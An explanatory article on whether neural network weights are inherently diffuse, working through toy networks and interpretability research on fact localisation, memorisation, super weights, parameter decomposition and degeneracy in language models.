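# Why neural network weights are diffuse, and whether deep learning makes them so

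## What it means for a network's weights to be diffuse

A neural network is a computer program made of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and after training the weights stay fixed. In a trained network, a skill or fact usually depends on many weights, each of which usually contributes to many other skills and facts as well. Such weights are called diffuse.

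People disagree about whether diffuseness is inherent to deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) or appears only when training data and computing power are too limited. The answer affects how much we can learn about a network by reading its weights. *Visualizing Weights*, an article on the machine-learning site Distill, compares this task to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions. Reverse engineering is much easier if each routine is in its own part of the program.

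### A network with eight weights

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units between input and output, and two outputs. The first input, $f$, is 1 if a text is in French and 0 if it isn't. The second, $q$, is 1 if the text is a question. Output $A$ should turn on a reply in French, and output $B$ should turn on an answer. Four weights lead into the hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$, and four lead out. This setting does the job:

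$$h_1 = 1f + 0q, \quad h_2 = 0f + 1q, \quad A = 1h_1 + 0h_2, \quad B = 0h_1 + 1h_2$$

For a French statement, $f = 1$ and $q = 0$, so $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0$, $A = 1$ and $B = 0$. These values are activations, and they change with each text while the eight weights stay the same. Hidden units are also called neurons. "In French" and "is a question" are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. A circuit is the set of units and weights that together carry out one behaviour. The circuit for replying in French is the route from $f$ through $h_1$ to $A$, including its two weights.

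Engineers set such numbers by gradient descent rather than by hand. Gradient descent works out how the error on an example would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose the weight from $f$ to $h_1$ starts at 0.5 instead of 1. A French statement then gives $A = 0.5$ where 1 is correct, a squared error of 0.25. The slope of the error is −1 for that weight, −0.5 for the weight from $h_1$ to $A$, and zero for the other six. With a step size of 0.1, the two weights become 0.6 and 1.05, $A$ rises to 0.63, and the squared error falls to about 0.14. The weight from $h_1$ to $A$ was already correct but moved anyway, because gradient descent changes any weight that influenced the error.

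### The claim about scarcity

In June 2026, users of Hacker News, a technology forum, discussed *They're Made Out of Weights*, a short story in dialogue about two observers who open up a language model. They find knowledge spread across eighty layers of numbers, with no dictionary, grammar rules or reasoning module. A commenter, noosphr, rejected this description, arguing that diffuseness is "a feature of sparse training data and little compute" rather than an innate property of deep learning models.

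The commenter, noosphr, argued that when the rules in the data are simple enough, they stop being spread over all the layers and become as easy to read as those of an expert system, an older type of program whose rules people write by hand. The rules of human language are badly defined, noosphr said, so a model trained on it ends up with a "soup of disjoint rules" spread over its weights. As evidence, noosphr cited the paper that introduced grokking, a network's late jump from memorising its training examples to answering unseen ones correctly. To illustrate the change in a small experiment, Google's PAIR research group trained a network on 1,200 strings of thirty binary digits to determine whether the first three contain an odd number of 1s. While the network was still memorising, it had large weights across the whole input, although the rule needs only three digits.

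In the thread, famouswaffles objected that the networks in the grokking paper had learned tables of mathematical operations, not language. Others replied that any set of symbol strings is a language in the formal sense. The objection still holds, because English and an operation table differ so much that training on one may not affect weights the way training on the other does. throw310822 accepted that the weights behind grammar tend to concentrate in particular places, though without a hard boundary around them, but thought this irrelevant to the story, which says only that nobody coded the grammar separately.

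The thread states the claim but offers no measurements to support it. *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong essay, takes an even stronger opposite view. It argues against trying to explain networks through their weights and activations, and holds that what gradient descent imprints on a network has "no reason to be concentrated in any one spot".

The claim also conflates two causes, how regular the rules in the data are and how much data and compute the training uses. Adding another trillion words of English to the training set would not make English grammar more regular. So noosphr could be right that the cause lies in the training set but wrong that more data would remove it.

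### What "diffuse" covers

The eight weights can take other values and still produce the same outputs. Here is a second network:

$$h_1 = 0.8f - 0.6q, \quad h_2 = 0.6f + 0.8q$$
$$A = 0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2, \quad B = -0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$$

Multiplying out gives $A = f$ and $B = q$, as before, but this network looks far more diffuse than the first in several ways.

Density means few weights are zero. All eight weights are non-zero here, compared with four in the first network. Non-locality means one function depends on many weights in many places. The French signal now reaches $A$ along two routes, which contribute 0.64 and 0.36. Multiple use means one weight or neuron serves unrelated functions. Unit $h_1$ goes up for French and down for questions, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

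The remaining property is redundancy, which means that a function survives the loss of many of the weights that carry it. The second network lacks it. Suppose the French reply turns on when $A$ exceeds 0.5. Without $h_1$, a French statement yields 0.36, so the reply fails. Without $h_2$, a French statement still yields 0.64, but a French question yields 0.16, so the reply fails for the question.

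A third network shows the reverse pattern. It has six hidden units, three that copy $f$ and three that copy $q$, and each output is the average of its own three. Half of the network's weights are zero, and no unit serves two functions. But if one French unit is removed, $A$ is still 0.67 and the reply comes on.

| | Non-zero weights | Weights between $f$ and $A$ | Features per hidden unit | $A$ for a French statement without $h_1$ |
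|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 4 of 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second network | 8 of 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Third network | 12 of 24 | 6 | 1 | 0.67 |

Multiple use does not require density either. In a layer with a thousand inputs, a neuron with only two non-zero incoming weights, one for French and one for recipes, is still polysemantic. Evidence about one property is therefore little help in judging the others. If an engineer can delete half of a network's weights without harm, the network is redundant, but each remaining weight may still serve a dozen functions. noosphr's complaint that one can't point to the place that encodes a rule is mainly about non-locality. Reading a rule off the weights, as one can with an expert system, would also require multiple use to be rare.

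### The choice of axes

The second network is the first with its hidden activations and outgoing weights rotated by about 37 degrees around the origin. If we plot the activations with $h_1$ on the horizontal axis and $h_2$ on the vertical axis, a French statement is at (1, 0) in the first network and a non-French question is at (0, 1). In the second network, they are at (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8).

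We can rewrite the second network using a new pair of axes, one through each of these points. On the first new axis, the French statement has the coordinate 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1 and the question has 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so French is back on a single axis. The network still computes the same function. We have changed only the basis, which is the set of axes used to write the activations and weights.

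Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make the general point with word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words. If an invertible linear transformation is applied to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow, the model computes the same function, but the embeddings have completely different axes. They call such a basis non-privileged, meaning that there is no particular reason to expect any individual axis to be meaningful.

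Published definitions of a localist code differ. *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (2025) uses the common definition, in which a localist code dedicates individual units to specific concepts and a distributed code spreads each concept over several overlapping units. The second network is distributed by that definition. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) instead calls a code localist if the patterns for different entities are orthogonal (at right angles to each other). A rotation preserves angles, so by this definition the second network is as localist as the first.

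Diffuseness is not just a matter of notation, because most layers apply a non-linear function to each unit separately. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With ReLU on the hidden units, the first network works as before. In the second, a non-French question gives $h_1 = -0.6$, which ReLU turns into 0, and the outputs become $A = 0.48$ and $B = 0.64$ instead of the correct 0 and 1. The rotation now changes what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues call the basis privileged in this case, and they think it makes sense to ask what a single neuron means only when the basis is privileged. Features may line up with the neurons of such a layer, though they often don't.

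Rotation mixes units only within one layer, so it cannot bring together a function whose parts lie in layer 3 and layer 60. It also cannot give each feature its own unit when a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, a condition called superposition. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of them however the axes are rotated.

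### Origins in the 1980s

In the 1980s, the connectionists, a group of psychologists and computer scientists who modelled the mind with networks of simple units, worked out the idea that a network keeps its knowledge in this form. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) proposed a model of memory along these lines in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) gave the classic statement of the idea in *Distributed Representations*. They contrasted local representations, in which one unit stands for each entity, with distributed ones, in which a pattern over many units stands for each entity (non-locality) and each unit helps represent many entities (multiple use).

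The paper's definition concerns activations, but it has a consequence for weights. When a pattern is not active, it does not exist anywhere in the network, though the connections can recreate it. Each connection helps to store many patterns, so no memory has a particular location. The paper presents this as an advantage. If the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weight changes also affect every similar pattern, so the network comes to expect that gorillas like onions too. In a network with one unit per animal, the designer has to add an extra process to get that effect.

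They pictured separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. They called this "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", which is close to what throw310822 argued forty years later.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a network to link 20 three-letter words to meanings chosen at random. The network had 30 units for letters, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for elements of meaning. After long training it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, and the network didn't lose any word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word.

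Adding noise to every connection of the intermediate units then cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. With retraining, the network recovered much faster than it had first learned. Words left out of the retraining also improved, although their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words. Every weight helps encode the retrained words, so retraining removes noise from every weight, which also helps the omitted words. The paper interprets this improvement as a signature of distributed representation that a network with a separate unit for each word would not show.

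The network had twenty intermediate units for twenty words, exactly enough to give each word its own unit, yet training still produced a distributed code. Lack of room therefore can't be the whole explanation in this case. The network was very small, though, and its units switched on and off at random, unlike those of most networks today. The word meanings also followed no rule that the network could have learned.

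### The word "sparse"

In noosphr's sentence, "sparse training data" most naturally means too few examples, either overall or of one kind. Elhage and colleagues use "sparse" for rarely active features, which are absent from most inputs however many inputs there are. In their experiments, a feature's sparsity is the set probability that it is zero.

How often a feature is active is a separate matter from how much data there is. If a thousand sentences in a collection of a billion concern one particular village, the data are plentiful, and a thousand examples may be enough to learn a good deal about the village, but the feature is active in only one sentence out of a million. Doubling the collection gives two thousand examples and leaves that rate unchanged. Conversely, if a collection has only fifty sentences, all in French, the data are scarce but the feature for French is always active.

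Rarity matters because it lets units share work cheaply, and the 1986 chapter includes a formula for this. Say that each intermediate unit responds to a set of $w$ words, that each word activates $u$ such units, and that any given element of meaning belongs to a proportion $p$ of all words. A wrong element comes on only if every active unit happens to support it. A unit withholds support if none of its other $w - 1$ words has the element, which happens with probability $(1-p)^{w-1}$. The chance of a false element is therefore

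$$\left(1 - (1-p)^{\,w-1}\right)^{u}$$

With 20 words per unit and 10 active units, an element found in 1% of words comes on falsely about once in 40 million cases. For an element found in 20% of words, the chance is 86%. Heavy sharing therefore causes very few errors when features are rare, but many when they are common. If sharing also works in trained networks because features are rare, more text of the same kind will not stop it, because the features will be just as rare. In that case, if "sparse" means that features are rare, more text would not be a remedy for half of the Hacker News claim.

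"Sparse" has a third use, for weights that are mostly zero, as opposed to dense. In this use it describes the trained network, not the data. A network can have rarely active features and dense weights. Neuroscience has a use related to the second. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014) describes a sparse distributed representation as a pattern in which a small fraction of the cells in an area are active. It falls between a code with one cell per concept and a dense code with up to half the cells active. This definition concerns activations, so a network can meet it whether its weights are sparse or dense.

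### Intrinsic in what sense

The claim that diffuseness is intrinsic to deep learning may mean that every trained network must be diffuse. This version is the easiest to refute because one counterexample is enough, and there are some for multiple use. Elhage and colleagues note that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, clearly correspond to single features such as curves, though such neurons seem rare in large language models. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) also gives examples of interpretable local codes inside a distributed network.

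A weaker reading is that standard training produces diffuse weights by default, even when data are ample and the network is wide (each layer has many units), but that a different training rule might not. The 1986 word network gives some support to this reading. A proper test would remove every shortage, keep the training rule, and check whether the weights stay diffuse.

On the last reading, which is noosphr's, diffuseness is a by-product of scarce data and compute, so weights should become less diffuse as both grow. But more compute can mean more units or more training steps, and there is no reason to assume that both affect the weights in the same way.

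The answer may well differ between the four properties. Density looks like a default that follows almost directly from how training is set up. In the worked example above, the four weights that started at exactly zero stayed there. But training normally starts from random numbers, so hardly any weight begins at zero, and plain gradient descent doesn't particularly favor stopping a weight there, however much data there is. There is no similarly simple argument for non-locality or multiple use.

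If the small network in the grokking experiment does learn a compact, legible rule for its operation table, then diffuse weights are avoidable. Whether they are the default for networks trained on language would remain open, because English may have no short, exact rule like the one behind an operation table.

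## How diffuse the weights of trained language models are

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each token, which every layer updates. Within a layer, several attention heads work in parallel to copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately, using two large weight matrices with a non-linear function between them. Researchers looking for a skill or fact in a transformer usually change or remove part of the activations, attention heads or MLPs and see which outputs change.

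### Where a fact is stored

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. On the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". On the second, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the Space Needle tokens, which makes "Seattle" unlikely. On the third, they keep the noise but restore the original activations for one token at one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carry information the model uses to predict it.

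They averaged the results over about a thousand facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token, over a window of neighbouring layers, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers hold the facts.

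To test this, they changed facts the model had learned by adding a rank-one matrix to a single MLP matrix, a method called ROME. Every row of a rank-one matrix is a multiple of the same row, so it responds to only one pattern of inputs and can produce only one pattern of outputs. The edits usually worked, and the model gave the new answer to reworded prompts too. But within that one matrix, which in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 × 1,600 entries, a rank-one edit typically changes nearly all of the roughly ten million weights by a small amount.

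Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact to a layer predicts where editing it will work. They traced facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, then edited the same facts at various layers. If tracing finds the layer where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at that layer. For individual facts, they found almost no relation between the tracing result at a layer and the success of an edit there. The choice of layer predicted success well, and adding the tracing result improved the prediction very little. They could overwrite a fact by editing an early layer even when tracing had located it in a later one.

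A successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the layer stored the old fact. In the first network of the previous section, for example, the French signal passes through two weights in a row, and changing either one changes the reply. Causal tracing has a related limit, because it restores activations and so shows where information passes on a given prompt. Neither experiment measures how many weights the fact depends on, so both leave non-locality open. They do rule out the simple picture in which each fact is stored in one layer and can be edited only there.

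Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They edited one MLP matrix of GPT-2 Small to make the model favour "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is", using a direction extracted from that matrix. For a similar gain, this edit disturbed seven unrelated prompts less than one built from a random direction. An edit built from the model's own activations on the prompt did better still, and it requires no theory of where the model stores its knowledge of opposites.

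Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, propose a different idea of location. If we write all of a network's weights as one long list, a fact could be a particular pattern of values in that list. The pattern might involve many neurons in several layers, yet a researcher could still remove it as a single object. Their test is that removing it should change the output on inputs that use the fact and on no others. Their example, the fact that the sky is blue, is a thought experiment, but it shows that a function can be highly non-local in the usual sense and still be separable from everything else in the network.

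### Memorised passages

Language models can reproduce some passages from their training data word for word. Such a passage should be easier to isolate in the weights than a rule of grammar, because the model uses the exact wording only to reproduce that passage.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, compared methods for finding the neurons responsible for a memorised passage. Removing the half a percent of neurons picked out by the best method made Pythia-6.9B forget more than half of the target passage on average. By this test, a passage depends heavily on a small share of the neurons, but those neurons have other uses too, since removing them often damaged other memorised passages.

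Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate all memorised text from everything else in one step. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) rises when the weights move in a given direction. Averaged over a large collection of text, curvature is low in a direction used for one memorised passage, because moving the weights that way greatly affects that passage but hardly affects other text. It is higher in a direction used for a general skill, because small effects on very many texts add up. The researchers therefore split weight matrices into rank-one parts, ranked them by average curvature, and removed those with the lowest curvature.

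OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data are public, recited nearly 100% of memorised passages before this edit and 3.4% after it. The researchers also tested historical quotations, which they had not used in choosing the edit. The model still recited 16.1% of these, compared with about 60% after BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which weights to remove from examples of memorised text. Scores on tests of logical reasoning stayed between 95% and 106% of their original values. Arithmetic scores fell much more, to about two-thirds of their original values on some tests, and the model also got worse at recalling facts without a text to consult.

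The result is evidence against complete multiple use, since the model could lose most of its verbatim recall and keep its reasoning. It doesn't show that each passage has its own place in the weights, because the edit removed a large group of directions together, and each direction runs through a whole matrix. The edit also damaged arithmetic, which suggests that the division is between widely shared and narrowly used directions. This model seems to rely on narrower mechanisms for arithmetic than a general rule.

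### Single weights that a model cannot lose

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing one weight can ruin a model with billions of them. In Llama-7B, this weight is in an MLP matrix in one of the first layers. Setting it to zero raised the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between. Perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on the text collection WikiText-2 and from 7.08 to 764 on another, C4. Average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70% to 35%.

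The paper's abstract reports a rise in perplexity of three orders of magnitude, but these figures for Llama-7B are increases by factors of about 214 and 108, which is closer to two. Either increase makes the model useless for generating text. As a control, the researchers removed 7,000 other unusually large weights, and WikiText-2 perplexity rose only to 6.08. They found between one and six super weights in each model they listed.

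The super weight produces a huge activation at one fixed position in the model's list of activations, whatever the prompt, and later layers carry it forward. Without the super weight, the model assigns too much probability to very common tokens such as "the" and the comma. When the researchers deleted the weight but restored the activation, average accuracy recovered from 35% to about 50%, so losing the activation accounts for a large part of the damage, but not all.

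A weight can be critical without holding any particular skill. Suppose the small network that replies in French and answers questions has a common factor $s$ on both outputs, so that $A = sf$ and $B = sq$, with $s = 1$. Setting $s$ to zero destroys both skills. But $s$ is the same number whether or not the text is in French, so inspecting it reveals nothing about how the network recognises French. To localise a skill, a researcher has to find weights whose removal breaks that skill and spares the others. The super weight is instead an extreme case of multiple use, because many skills depend on it. It shows that redundancy has exceptions, while the 7,000 harmless deletions show how much redundancy there is elsewhere.

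### Splitting a matrix into simple parts

All these experiments remove units or directions that the researchers picked out by some prior rule. Parameter decomposition instead tries to learn what the natural parts of the weights are. Here is a matrix with no zero entries, written as the sum of two rank-one parts:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

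Suppose that French texts give this matrix the input activations (1, 1) and recipes give it (1, −1). For a French text, the outputs are 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 − 2 = 2. Both come entirely from the left-hand part, since the right-hand part outputs 0 and 0. For a recipe, the outputs are 2 and 6, all from the right-hand part.

The matrix has no zero entries, and every weight has multiple uses. For example, setting the −2 to zero changes the outputs to (4, 4) for French and (2, 4) for recipes, which are both wrong. The matrix can also be split into one part for French and one for recipes. If we remove half of the recipe part, all four entries change, but a French text still gives exactly (4, 2).

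The same matrix also splits into its two columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

These parts are just as simple and also add up exactly, but both are needed for French texts and both are needed for recipes. The French-and-recipe split is better only because of the inputs the network receives. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the columns would be the better parts. Parameter decomposition methods therefore look for simple parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on each input.

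In the small example, rotating the input axes would achieve the same result, since rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic, as Shi, Li and colleagues note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Unlike rotation, parameter decomposition can find more parts than a matrix has rows or columns, and parts that span several layers.

### Decomposing toy networks

The attribution-based method of Braun and colleagues starts with a set of parts, each as large as the network. For each input, it estimates how much each part contributes to the output, keeps the highest-scoring parts, and trains them to reproduce the network's output on their own. It also trains the parts to sum to the original weights and penalises complicated ones.

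The researchers tested the method on small networks for which they knew what the parts should be. One network squeezes five features through two dimensions and then recovers them. Standard matrix methods can find at most two parts in its 2 × 5 weight matrix, but the new method found five, one per feature. These parts were about 11% too short but pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. In another network, 50 neurons compute 100 functions, and the method found a part for each function. Removing the relevant parts caused large errors, while removing unrelated ones changed the outputs only slightly. When the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers, the method still found parts that ran through both layers, although more of them mixed two functions.

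These toy results prove that weights can be diffuse by entry, by neuron and even by layer while a clean set of parts exists underneath. But the method needs a great deal of memory, because each part is as big as the network, and it works only when the researchers choose its settings within a narrow range. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a cheaper method that splits each matrix into rank-one parts. A small additional network gives every part an importance score $g$ between 0 and 1 for each input. The method then multiplies the part by

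$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with $g = 1$ stays whole, while a part with $g = 0$ may shrink by any amount. Training pushes the scores down but requires the output to stay the same, so a part should keep a high score only if the network needs it. In the matrix above, a French text would give the French part a score of 1 and the recipe part a score of 0. This method recovered the known parts in all the toy networks that the researchers tried, including two that had defeated the attribution-based method.

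### Decomposing language models

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a whole language model, which they trained on ordinary text. The model has four layers and 67 million weights. Their method, VPD, differs from the stochastic one mainly in that it doesn't only shrink the low-scoring parts at random, but also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

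This change prevents a form of cheating. A method could create a separate part for each training example, set its values to give the right output, and label all other parts unimportant. It would reproduce every output but reveal nothing about the network. This fails if the unimportant parts must be removable in any combination, because some combinations leave many of the created parts in place, and these interfere with each other.

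VPD found about 10,000 parts in active use across the model's 24 decomposed matrices. On average, the model needed 205 of them (2.1%) at each token. This is between eight and nine parts per matrix, and each matrix has at least 768 rows and columns. Many of the parts responded to recognisable kinds of text. In the attention layers, parts typically spanned several heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only fragments of such a part.

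The sparse description keeps only the parts that score above zero, which raises the model's loss on unseen text from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. So either some of what the model learned later lies in the parts that the method leaves out, or the method misjudges which parts matter.

The gap is larger in the adversarial tests. The researchers compared the predictions before and after removal using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. When they searched for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts for 20 steps, the divergence was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so the predictions were unrelated to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that no decomposition should have to survive every such attack, because an adversary can add up tiny side effects from many parts that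 normally do nothing. They also say they don't know how much robustness is enough. Until someone settles this, the figure of 205 is an estimate that depends on the method, rather than a measured property of the model.

Results on larger models are less encouraging for VPD. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. They showed an automated judge four texts on which one part was active and a fifth on which a different part was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

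| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |

On the two larger models, VPD's parts could be told apart no better than chance. A stricter rule for counting a part as active, which should have helped VPD, made little difference. The developers of a competing method ran this test on only one matrix per model, so the result may reflect the difficulty of training VPD on deep networks more than it reflects their weights. Yan and colleagues had similar trouble on a single matrix of GPT-2 Small, where the standard version of VPD never matched the original model closely enough to be included in the main comparison.

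ASPD gets clearer parts by tying each one to a feature in the activations and training the parts to reproduce the matrix's output. It omits VPD's training objectives on the parameters and on removing parts, because Cao and colleagues found that these had mixed or negative effects. But those objectives are meant to keep a method close to the mechanisms the network uses. Readable parts that reproduce a matrix's outputs on typical text may be a good substitute for the matrix without being its actual components.

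Editing a model partly tests whether its parts are separate. On Qwen-3-8B, Cao and colleagues picked a feature, removed the parts that affected it most, and measured how much it changed relative to all other features. This ratio was 6.7 times as high as when they removed the same number of random parts. But the ratio for the selected parts was only 0.053, so the measured change in the other features was about nineteen times the change in the target, and the parts are far from separate.

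They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small and studied a task that researchers had already mapped. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". One attention head helps by attending to the repeated name, so that later heads avoid it. Removing one pair of parts from this head largely suppressed that attention. Some diffuseness remained even in the new coordinates. For example, they had hoped to find a part in another head as specific as "follows John", but the part they found responded to tokens that follow any name.

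### Splitting a matrix into sparse factors

The parts in VPD and ASPD have rank one, but each usually involves nearly every row and column of its matrix. Yan and colleagues look for parts with few connections using Sparse Weight Decomposition, which approximates a dense matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ in which most entries of both $A$ and $B$ are zero. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a rank-one part that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs.

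The researchers replaced single MLP matrices with sparse factors in GPT-2 Small, in three Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion weights, and in Qwen3.5-27B. Their decomposition needed fewer connections than others of equal accuracy to preserve the model's performance on a task, such as choosing the right pronoun. To test whether factorising alone was enough, they also split the GPT-2 matrix into exact but dense factors. These needed more connections than the sparse factors for the same performance, so the advantage depended on sparsity.

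This mainly concerns density. A matrix with hardly any zeros can have a close approximation with half as many non-zero numbers if we introduce suitable intermediate units. The approximation gets worse when every matrix in a model is replaced. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, at about 68% sparsity, gave a loss of 3.90 on unseen text. Retraining the remaining non-zero numbers reduced the loss to 3.44, about the same as for a comparison model trained with sparse weights from the start. But retraining changes the network, so the final result shows that a good sparse-factor network can be reached from a dense one, not that the dense network had a hidden sparse structure.

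The method can also give different parts if the starting point, sample of text or target sparsity changes, and it doesn't identify one set as the true one. Yan and colleagues interpreted only six parts in their main semantic check, which used a task about comparing numbers, and four of the six seemed to concern numbers or quantities. For the largest model they tested, the evidence covers a single matrix. No one has yet shown that all the weights of a language model of the size people use can be split into parts that are readable, sparsely used and faithful to the original computation.

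### Weights that play no part

Some of the apparent diffuseness may come from weights that do nothing. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that many parameters of a trained network take no part in its computation and obscure the structure of the rest. They call a network degenerate when many different settings of its weights implement the same function.

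The matrix from the earlier example shows how this happens. Suppose that the network only ever receives French texts, as the activations (1, 1). We can then add any multiple of (1, −1) to either row without changing an output, because the two changes cancel. So the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{does the same work as} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

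and both give (4, 2). Half of the non-zero entries were unnecessary. Yet simply deleting entries from the dense version would not reveal this, since setting any one of them to zero spoils the output. The idle part of the matrix is a combination of weights, and no single weight is idle.

This differs from redundancy, because the idle combinations back nothing up. They have no effect on the network's outputs in the first place.

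Bushnaq and colleagues identify three sources of such freedom, without claiming that the list is complete. The first, shown in the example, is that the activations entering a layer don't vary in every possible direction. The second is that later layers may ignore some directions in a layer's output, so weights that write only in those directions are free to vary. The third is a group of ReLU units that switch on for exactly the same inputs. These units act together like a linear layer, so their weights can be mixed without changing the result.

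They also propose a way to count the weights that matter. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of all weight settings whose outputs differ from the original network's by an average squared error of less than $\epsilon$. The effective parameter count is

$$N_{\text{eff}}(\epsilon) = 2\,\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon)$$

If the error grows with the square of the change in each of $k$ weights, each weight can move by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ before the error becomes too large. The volume then grows as $\epsilon^{k/2}$, and the formula gives $k$. Directions that don't affect the outputs increase the volume but not the exponent, so they don't contribute to the count. In the French-only example, the formula gives two, although the matrix has four weights.

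The effective count depends on how large an error one ignores. Networks trained for a finite time contain some noise, and Bushnaq and colleagues cite a small network trained on modular addition whose loss improves when certain parts are removed. They conjecture that a description free of all these degeneracies would need only as many numbers as the effective count. They draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models with many equivalent settings, which predicts that learning is biased towards degenerate solutions. Its results strictly apply only to an ideal learner at the lowest possible loss, so Bushnaq and colleagues modify the theory before applying it to real networks.

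The effective count also depends on the data. If we add recipes to the French texts in the example, the activations vary in both directions and the count rises from two to four. More varied data can therefore bring unused weights into use. But the matrix with two zeros no longer works, because it would also give (4, 2) for a recipe. In this case richer data make the dense matrix necessary, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the claim about scarcity.

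## Why gradient descent spreads a function over many weights

Gradient descent usually ends at a spread-out setting of the weights, even when a more compact one would fit the training data perfectly. This happens because of how training starts and how it corrects errors.

### A random start and a shared correction

The weights start as random numbers, so they are dense before training begins. In a common scheme, the starting weights of a neuron with $n$ inputs have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.03 for 1,000 inputs.

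Take a layer that multiplies its input activations $x_j$ by weights $w_{ij}$ and adds up the results to get its outputs $y_i$. For one example, gradient descent changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,\delta_i\,x_j$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta_i$ is how fast the error rises with $y_i$. A weight stays put only if its input is silent or its output has no effect on the error.

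Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and its output should be higher by 1. Raising one weight by 1 would be enough, but gradient descent raises all 1,000 weights by 0.001 because they all have the same influence on the output. Each change is about 3% of a typical starting weight, so what the neuron learned is a small shift in each of its random starting weights.

An example with two weights shows that this spreading isn't due to a lack of data. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation because both detect French, and the output should be 1 when both are 1. The output is then $w_1 + w_2$, so any two weights that add up to 1 are correct, including (1, 0). Both weights start at zero, the step size is 0.1, and the error is $(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2$. The slope is −2 for both weights, so the first step gives (0.2, 0.2). The next two steps give (0.32, 0.32) and (0.392, 0.392),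 and training ends at (0.5, 0.5).

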